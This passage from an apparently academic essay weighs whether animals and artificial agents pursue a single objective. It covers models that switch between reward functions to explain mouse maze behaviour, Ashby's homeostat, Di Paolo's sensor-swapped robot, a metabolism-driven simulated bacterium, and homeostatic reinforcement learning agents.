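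In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) removed the limit on how far back the memory goes. Their model estimates which intention the mouse has using a recurrent neural network, a program that updates a running summary at each step. With three intentions, it scored −0.65 on the 238 sequences, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to what the mouse did. If these are natural logarithms for each step, the typical probability rose from about 48% to about 52%. Guessing among the four possible actions would give 25%.

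Sheng and colleagues also varied the number of reward functions:

| Number of reward functions | Score on held-out data | Typical probability of the mouse's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Going from one reward function to three raises the score a good deal, but adding more keeps raising it, so the data don't show that three is the true number. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains get smaller from four onwards and because Ke and colleagues had also used three. The maze also has only two obvious goals, water and home, which leaves exploring as the third. When they replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, another common type of network, three reward functions scored no better than one.

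The scores may also be too high, because at each step the network receives the mouse's current action as well as its location. Suppose one reward function makes a left turn 90% likely and another makes a right turn 90% likely. A network that already has the turn as an input can select the matching reward function every time and score 90%, even if the mouse turns at random. If Sheng and colleagues scored the held-out data this way, some of the apparent advantage of having more reward functions comes from giving the network the answer. They could check by giving the network only the actions before the one it has to predict.

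### Thirsty and sated mice

Comparing thirsty and sated mice should show whether thirst changes the rewards. For the mice with enough water, Ashwood and colleagues again found a map that rewarded the entrance, but the other map rewarded many places throughout the maze. Zhu and colleagues likewise found a "tired" intention and an "exploring" one, and the mice usually switched quickly from exploring to tired.

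This fits the idea that thirst makes water rewarding and that a mouse without thirst explores. But the comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from the effect of having somewhere to drink, because the sated mice had no port. Ashwood and colleagues found that the place where the port would have been was worth about as much to the sated mice as an average location, as we would expect of any mouse, thirsty or not, if there was no water there. The thirsty mice might also have explored more without a port.

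The homeward reward is more informative because it appeared in both groups. Thirst and the 90-second wait can't explain why the sated mice went home. They may have wanted food, rest or safety, but the recordings don't show which.

### One reward function that includes the body

Switching between "thirsty" and "tired" is compatible with a single objective if both are conditions of the body. Suppose the mouse in the two rooms starts out thirsty and drinks its fill halfway through. It picks the water room for 88% of its first 100 choices and 12% of its next 100. A fixed reward for each room has to treat the rooms as equal, and predicts 50% throughout. Two reward functions that switch halfway, with differences of 2 and −2, predict both halves correctly. So does a single rule:

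reward of water room − reward of nest = 4 × thirst − 2

where thirst is 1 at the start and 0 once the mouse is full. The drive formula is a more specific rule of the same kind. When a switching model beats a fixed one, we learn that the fixed model left out something that matters, and thirst is an obvious candidate.

The researchers often cite the body to explain their modelling choices. Ke and colleagues let switching depend on location partly because a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again. Sheng and colleagues wanted a longer memory because fatigue and satiation build up over time. In one of their simulations, an agent became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, and the network's estimates tracked this hidden build-up of frustration. A network that can do this might also be estimating a mouse's thirst from how long ago it last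 drank.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models the reward as fixed features multiplied by weights that change over time. If researchers could instead calculate those weights from measured thirst and fatigue using a fixed rule, the changing reward would become a single function of the mouse's surroundings and its body.

A switching model can also find several intentions where there is only one goal. Sheng and colleagues applied their model to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and found four intentions that they named approach, grasp, carry and idle. They take this as evidence that both animals and artificial agents switch between goals. But someone who wants to move a cup has to approach, grasp and carry it, all for the same purpose. If the model leaves out this plan, moving from one step to the next looks like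 a change of reward.

### What would count against a single objective

A single objective based on bodily needs would be hard to defend if an animal's switches between intentions followed no bodily variable. Zhu and colleagues' second experiment might seem to be such a case. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. Of the descriptions that Zhu and colleagues found easy to interpret, the one that fit best had three intentions. In "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. They chose correctly less often in the other two, "disengaged" and "exploration". Exploration appeared mostly just after the water had moved, and lasted only a few trials.

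Thirst probably hadn't changed in those few trials, so a bodily variable is unlikely to explain the switch to exploration. We don't need a second reward function to explain it either. An unexpected failure gives the mouse new information about where the water is, so even a mouse that wants only water has a reason to try the other spout. Disengagement may be different, since a mouse that has drunk enough has less reason to choose carefully.

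Ke and colleagues' other data set is harder to explain by bodily needs. Mice wandered around an empty arena without food or water while researchers recorded movements such as grooming and sniffing, and dopamine levels in part of the brain. A model that switched between reward functions predicted the sequence of movements better than models without rewards. In two of the modes, the inferred rewards were moderately correlated with dopamine (0.40 and 0.48). No obvious need explains the switches, although tiredness or growing familiarity with the arena might. The sequence of grooming and sniffing could also reflect habit more than reward, and a correlation with dopamine in only some of the modes does not rule that out.

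New motives acquired through experience would be stronger evidence for the enactivist view. Ke and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sezener and colleagues in which the reward maps of freely moving rats changed after training. But these maps assign rewards to places. If a rat learns that one corner contains food, that corner's reward on the map rises, even though the rat wanted food all along. To show that the rat had acquired a new motive, researchers would need to define rewards by outcomes, such as food and warmth, and find that the old list of outcomes no longer predicted the rat's behaviour.

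The labyrinth studies are poorly suited to finding new motives. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips and left out roughly the first 25 by each animal, because they weren't studying learning. Zhu and colleagues used the same selection. All four labyrinth models also use one set of reward maps for the whole data set, so a motive that developed during the night would appear, at best, as a mode that was rare at first.

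### Testing the body against the switch

None of the four labyrinth studies measured thirst or fatigue, or compared switching between rewards with a single reward that depended on the body's state. Yamaguchi and colleagues varied feeding, but they fitted fed and starved worms separately and didn't test whether one function could describe both.

The existing labyrinth recordings would allow a rough first test. Since the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, researchers could estimate from each mouse's visits how much it had drunk and when. They could give a single reward function this estimate and the time until the port would next give water. If that function predicted held-out behaviour as well as a model that switches between three reward functions, the switching would add little.

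A proper test would need new measurements. Ke and colleagues suggest using variants of their model to test hypotheses about behaviour, and the same approach could include the body. Each mouse would explore the same maze, with a working port, on some nights when it was thirsty and on others when it wasn't. Researchers would track its water balance from its weight and intake, its temperature from an implant, and how long it had been awake. They would then compare four models:

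- one reward function that depends on location and recent events
- one reward function that also depends on the measured state of the body
- several reward functions that switch according to location and recent events
- several reward functions that switch according to the measured state of the body

The first model is needed because the published comparisons gave memory to the switching models but not to the single one. The researchers would fit all four models to nights when the mice were very thirsty or not thirsty, and test them on nights when the mice were moderately thirsty. On some of those test nights, they would put water directly into a mouse's stomach partway through. A reward that depends on thirst should then change at once, while a model that relies on visits to the port would not account for the extra water.

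Testing mice at moderate thirst would also help to distinguish one reward function from several. In the two-room example, the single rule predicts that a mouse with a thirst of 0.75 will pick the water room 73% of the time. A model that switches between the two old reward functions gives the same average if the mouse is in the thirsty mode 80% of the time. But if each mode lasts for many choices, the switching model predicts long runs of nest choices, with the mouse picking the nest twice in a row about 17% of the time, compared with 7% under the single rule. Mice that are both hungry and thirsty do tend to persist with one need, so the switching model might well fit better. A defender of a single objective could then add a penalty for changing course, but would have to estimate its size from one group of nights and use it to predict choices on the others.

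To test for new motives, the researchers could keep the mice in the maze for several weeks and give them something they had never encountered, such as a running wheel. They would fit the second model, whose single reward depends on the body, to the mice's behaviour in the first week, then use it to predict their behaviour in the last week, with the mice in the same range of bodily states. If a mouse came to give up water for the wheel, and no measurement of its body accounted for the change, the reward function from the first week would have failed to predict its behaviour.

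## Artificial agents built with and without an objective

Researchers have to infer what a mouse is trying to do, but they know what they built into an artificial agent. If an agent built without an objective behaves in a lifelike way, lifelike behaviour doesn't require one. If an agent given only bodily needs learns to walk and forage, those needs are enough to produce that behaviour. It can still be hard to tell whether an agent lacks an objective, because a designer can also introduce one through the limits the agent must stay within, or through the score used to choose which designs to keep.

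### A machine that rewires itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat* in the 1940s. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives an equation for their motion:

acceleration of xᵢ = h × (aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + …) − j × velocity of xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how far magnet i is from its centre, the weights a describe the wiring, and h and j are constants. With a single unit and a weight of −1, a displaced magnet swings back and settles at its centre. With a weight of +1, it keeps moving away from it.

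Each magnet had limits. If one went past them, a switch kept changing some of the weights at random until the magnets settled within their limits. Ashby called this *ultrastability*.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects a plane's ailerons (the flaps that control roll) the wrong way round, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse. A homeostat would do the same at first, but once the roll passed certain limits, it would try other wirings until one levelled the plane.

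Ashby tested the machine itself in a similar way. When he reversed the effect of one unit on another, the machine became unstable and rewired itself until a second reversal cancelled his. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine again became unstable and rewired itself, but the new wiring worked only while the fibre was in place.

Ashby hadn't thought of the fibre when he built the machine, but its fixed rule, "change the wiring if a magnet is out of bounds", still dealt with it. This is only weak evidence against the argument from historical change, because the fibre changed how the magnets moved and not which quantities mattered.

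No evolutionary search scored the homeostat, but Ashby chose its limits, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that we can interpret them as a goal. An objective that gives 1 for each moment within the limits would express that goal, although the machine only tries wirings at random and keeps the first that works. Battle's *Ashby's mobile homeostat* simulated the machine as a robot and found that this search took longer with more units. If each unit had a one in five chance of landing on a suitable setting, and all had to be right at once, four units would need 625 tries on average and ten would need nearly 10 million.

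Ashby proposed that animals adapt in the same way. His first example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When an experimenter sends a cloud of coloured particles at it, *Stentor* bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that brings it food, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. Like the homeostat, it keeps changing its behaviour until the trouble stops. But its search isn't random, because it usually tries these responses in the same order, from the least disruptive to the most.

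Enactivists can answer that the homeostat's limits matter only to Ashby, because a homeostat with its magnets stuck outside them is as intact as one that has settled.

### A robot with its eyes swapped

In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that steered towards lights. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with* (2010) explains that he was reproducing, in a minimal form, a 1962 experiment by Taylor on how a person adapts to wearing goggles that swap left and right.

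The robot had a light sensor on each side, two wheels, and a small neural network between them. Each simulated neuron had a preferred range of activity, and its connections changed only when its activity left that range. When Di Paolo swapped the two sensors, a light on the left registered on the right, so the robot turned away from it. The disruption pushed neurons out of their ranges, and their connections began to change. In successful cases, the robot eventually approached lights again.

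An evolutionary search scored these robots on approaching lights and keeping their neurons in range, so Di Paolo's objective shaped them before the test began. But the search never scored a robot with swapped sensors, so it didn't select directly for recovery. Recovery was possible because the search had rewarded light-seeking and stable neurons together, which linked the two. Without that link, a robot might have stabilised its neurons by staying in the dark.

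Enactivists can say that the score explains where the robot came from but not how it works now, as Barandiaran and Rama say of natural selection and the heart. That is fair as a claim about mechanism, since the finished robot doesn't use the score. But the robot loses nothing if its neurons stay out of range, so it has no more at stake than the homeostat. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) returns to these models and asks whether habits could count as self-maintaining identities. If light-seeking were part of a network of habits that would fade without one another, the robot would have something to lose, but a designer who fixes each neuron's range in advance hasn't yet built such a network.

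### A bacterium that swims by its metabolism

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, built a simulated bacterium without an evolutionary search. The bacterium has no receptors. It contains a catalyst that uses a raw material and a source of energy to make more of itself. The catalyst also breaks down, so it disappears if supplies run out. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more often it tumbles, so it tumbles on the spot when well supplied and swims on when poorly supplied.

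The researchers spread 100 of these bacteria over a square 200 units wide and ran six experiments:

- Around a single source of food, the bacteria gathered near the middle.
- When a second food was available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were and ignored the first.
- With two sources of food, a chemical that blocked the use of one made them leave that source and not the other.
- When a toxin appeared in one area, they moved away from it.
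- When a food was useless without an ingredient found elsewhere, it attracted only bacteria that had already picked up the ingredient.
- When the raw material, the energy source and a toxin each had a different distribution, they gathered where their metabolism ran well enough, and not where either resource was most plentiful.

Egbert and colleagues argue that such a cell could respond correctly to chemicals that neither it nor its ancestors had ever met. If two substances were each poisonous alone but nourishing together, the cell would settle where they mixed and leave places that had only one. A cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do this. They didn't simulate that case, but the toxin experiment supports the general point, because the bacteria avoided the toxin without anyone having written a rule for it.

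The modellers did, however, write the reactions that made the toxin toxic, and they chose the model's constants by hand, partly to produce the phenomena they were interested in. Their aims therefore influenced the bacteria even without automatic scoring. Egbert and colleagues say that someone needs to check how far the results depend on those constants.

The second experiment rules out the simplest objective, maximising the catalyst. A bacterium with that objective would have left the adequate food around it for the richer source. The result would fit an objective that is flat above some threshold, like the one that represents the limits of viability.

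In the mechanistic sense, the model is closer to having a single objective than enactivists might like. One number, the concentration of catalyst, combines the effects of every chemical the cell meets and controls how it swims. An enactivist can reply that the metabolism consists of making the catalyst, so the catalyst isn't a score that one part of the cell computes for the rest. The catalyst does differ from a stored reward in where the number comes from, but a single number still guides the cell.

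Experiments on real bacteria have given mixed results. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use and ignores some that it can, as the biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, by contrast, blocking the use of one food removes the attraction to that food alone, as in the simulation. Later researchers found that metabolism has some influence in *E. coli* too. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, simulated basic versions of both methods and found that each failed to keep the cell alive in some situations, but that a simple switch between them could combine their strengths. A real cell may therefore rely partly on inherited receptors and partly on its current needs.

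Some programs labelled enactive contain a reward function. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) compared an "enactive" learner with an ordinary reinforcement learner in a maze with scattered food. The enactive learner received no reward for food, but Hadfi assigned +10 to a successful step, −1 to a step into a wall and −0.3 to a turn. It learned to avoid walls. When it planned very short sequences, it collected 50 to 60 units of food, against about 20 for the other agent, but this advantage disappeared with longer sequences. The values concern the agent's own movements, but the programmer supplied them, just as a programmer would supply a reward for food.

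### Learning to walk in order to eat

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, designers give the agent an explicit objective, which is to reduce its drive. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent that has to fetch its food will learn to move as a side effect of regulating its body. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an earlier study by Yoshida and others found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This makes sense because an agent that gets the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop eating when it is full.

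Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, asked whether such an agent also balances its diet as animals do. Their simulated animal had four legs and eight joints, and it got two hypothetical nutrients from red and blue balls. A neural network set the force on each joint 20 times a second. The animal died if either nutrient went too far above or below its set point.

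Biologists study diet by giving an animal a single unbalanced food and measuring how much it eats. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, but its only food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. Researchers have described three ways in which different animals compromise:

| Rule | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the target | 6 | 12 |
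| Equal distance: let the excess of one equal the shortage of the other | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| No interaction: regulate one nutrient, here protein, and ignore the other | 10 | 20 |

Yoshida and colleagues produced all three patterns with the same reward by changing the animal's metabolism. In one version, the two nutrients ran down separately, which gave the closest-distance rule. In another, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, which gave equal distance. In the third, the body discarded one nutrient, which gave no interaction. The researchers tested trained animals 20 times on each diet and compared the results with curves that biologists had reported for locusts. The results matched the curves well overall, except that the animals overate somewhat when the food contained mostly the red nutrient. The animals had learned that blue balls relieved a shortage of blue, and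 they kept eating them in the test even though every ball there had the same contents.

The first two rules follow almost directly from the set-up, which makes the result less surprising. The reward penalises the squared distance from the set point, so an animal whose nutrients run down separately should get as close to it as possible. If a surplus of one nutrient cancels an equal shortage of the other, the body is at its set points exactly when the surplus and the shortage are equal. The simulation shows that an agent can discover these solutions while also learning to control its legs, but it doesn't show that locusts reach them in the same way. Yoshida and colleagues also left out animals that died during the test.

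The reward wasn't purely bodily either, because the researchers helped the training along with small penalties for tilting the torso and for using force. Their drive was a plain sum of squares, so a shortage of one nutrient didn't reduce the value of the other, whereas it does in Keramati and Gutkin's version.

In a second experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the first metabolism and made the blue nutrient count up to 16 times as much as the red. The animals' diet gradually changed from the closest-distance pattern to something near the no-interaction one. So two different causes, a body that discards a nutrient and a drive that gives it little weight, lead to much the same diet. We couldn't tell which was responsible from records of what an animal eats, but a physiologist could check whether the body stores the neglected nutrient.

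Later work extends the framework to agents that share needs, as in Yoshida and Man's simulations from 2025, and to machines that have other work to do. Candia-Rivera, writing in 2026, suggests subtracting a penalty for poor internal condition from a machine's reward for its task:

reward = task reward − λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the machine's condition counts. Candia-Rivera says this may ensure that success at the task can't make up for severe internal instability. But if λ is 1 and the penalty is 5, a task reward of 6 more than makes up for it. To rule out such trades, the penalty would have to grow without limit as the machine approached failure, or the designer would have to forbid the dangerous states altogether.

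### One learner or four

An agent with several needs can combine them into one reward before it learns, or learn about each need separately and combine the results when it acts. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) and then published a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023).

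In the 2022 experiment, an agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It had four internal variables, which each rose when the agent found the matching resource and otherwise slowly fell. One version of the agent had a single neural network and a reward based on the combined drive. The other had four smaller networks with the same total number of parameters. Each of the four received the same information about the agent's body and surroundings, but a reward for only one need. At each step, the agent added up the values that the four networks gave to each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Dulberg and colleagues gave both versions the discount factor that had suited the single network best.

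The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, while the four networks did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because the needs conflict. When the network for water leads the agent to the water corner, the network for food also learns about that corner, where it would not have led the agent.

In another test, the researchers fixed one internal variable at 20, far above its set point of 5, halfway through a run of 30,000 steps. The agent with four networks kept its other variables steady, while the agent with one network was badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

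The two agents differed in their rewards as well as their number of networks, so the rewards may explain part of this difference. With the exponents in the study, the combined drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the gaps. If one variable is stuck 15 units too high and another is 1 unit too low, correcting the second lowers the combined drive by only about 0.002. The separate network for that need receives a reward of 1 for the same correction. The single network therefore had very little to learn from after the disturbance. A fairer comparison would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards, which is still one number.

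Separate learners can also mislead the agent if each estimates future reward as if it will control every later move. Suppose one path offers food worth 6 and water worth 6. Another leads to a fork, with food worth 10 on one side and water worth 10 on the other, and the agent can have only one. The food learner values the second path at 10, assuming the agent will choose food, and the water learner values it at 10, assuming the agent will choose water. These values add up to 20, compared with 12 for the first path, so the agent takes the second path and gets 10 instead of 12.

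In the mechanistic sense, the agent with four networks has four objectives, since each network learns from its own reward. But Dulberg and colleagues judged both agents by a single number, the average total distance from the set points. By that measure, dividing the work was a better way to pursue one objective. The result supports Vamplew and colleagues' case for separate signals as a mechanism, but it doesn't rule out describing what the agent achieves with one number.

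Dividing a network into modules can help an agent even when it has only one goal. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compared modular and undivided networks in agents that had to steer to a target. The agents with undivided networks coped less well with unfamiliar conditions, even after ten times as much training. So a modular agent's advantage isn't, by itself, evidence that it needs several objectives. Showing that would require a case in which no single score could rank the agent's behaviour correctly.

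### What a simulation can show

A successful simulation shows that the mechanisms built into it are enough to produce its behaviour. Drive reduction, with some help with posture and effort, is enough for a simulated animal to walk and balance its diet. A catalyst that controls tumbling is enough for a simulated cell to gather near food. Neither result shows that real animals or bacteria work this way, because another mechanism might produce the same behaviour. For example, receptors can also guide a cell to food.

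Simulations are more decisive against claims that something is impossible. If someone said that only an agent with a stored reward could avoid a poison it had never met, the simulated bacterium would be a counterexample. An agent that learned to walk from drive reduction would refute the claim that learning to walk requires a specific reward for walking.

None of these simulated bodies is precarious in the enactivist sense. When the four-legged animal's nutrients go out of range, the program ends the run and starts another. The programmers could delete that rule and the legs would work just as well. The simulated bacterium comes closer, since its catalyst would vanish from the model without food. But swimming uses no energy in the model, so a cell whose metabolism had stopped would keep swimming in straight lines. Egbert and colleagues say that later versions should include the energy needed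 to move.

A more detailed simulation could make every part of the cell depend on the others. An enactivist would still say that the computer, not the simulated metabolism, keeps the cell going. Someone who thinks that organisation matters and material doesn't could answer that, inside the simulated world, the cell has as much to lose as a real one. More runs of the program would not settle that disagreement, which matters little for predicting what a cell will do but a great deal for deciding whether anything can be bad for it. To avoid the problem, an engineer would have to build a physical machine that continually repaired and replaced its own working parts, and that fell apart if it stopped.
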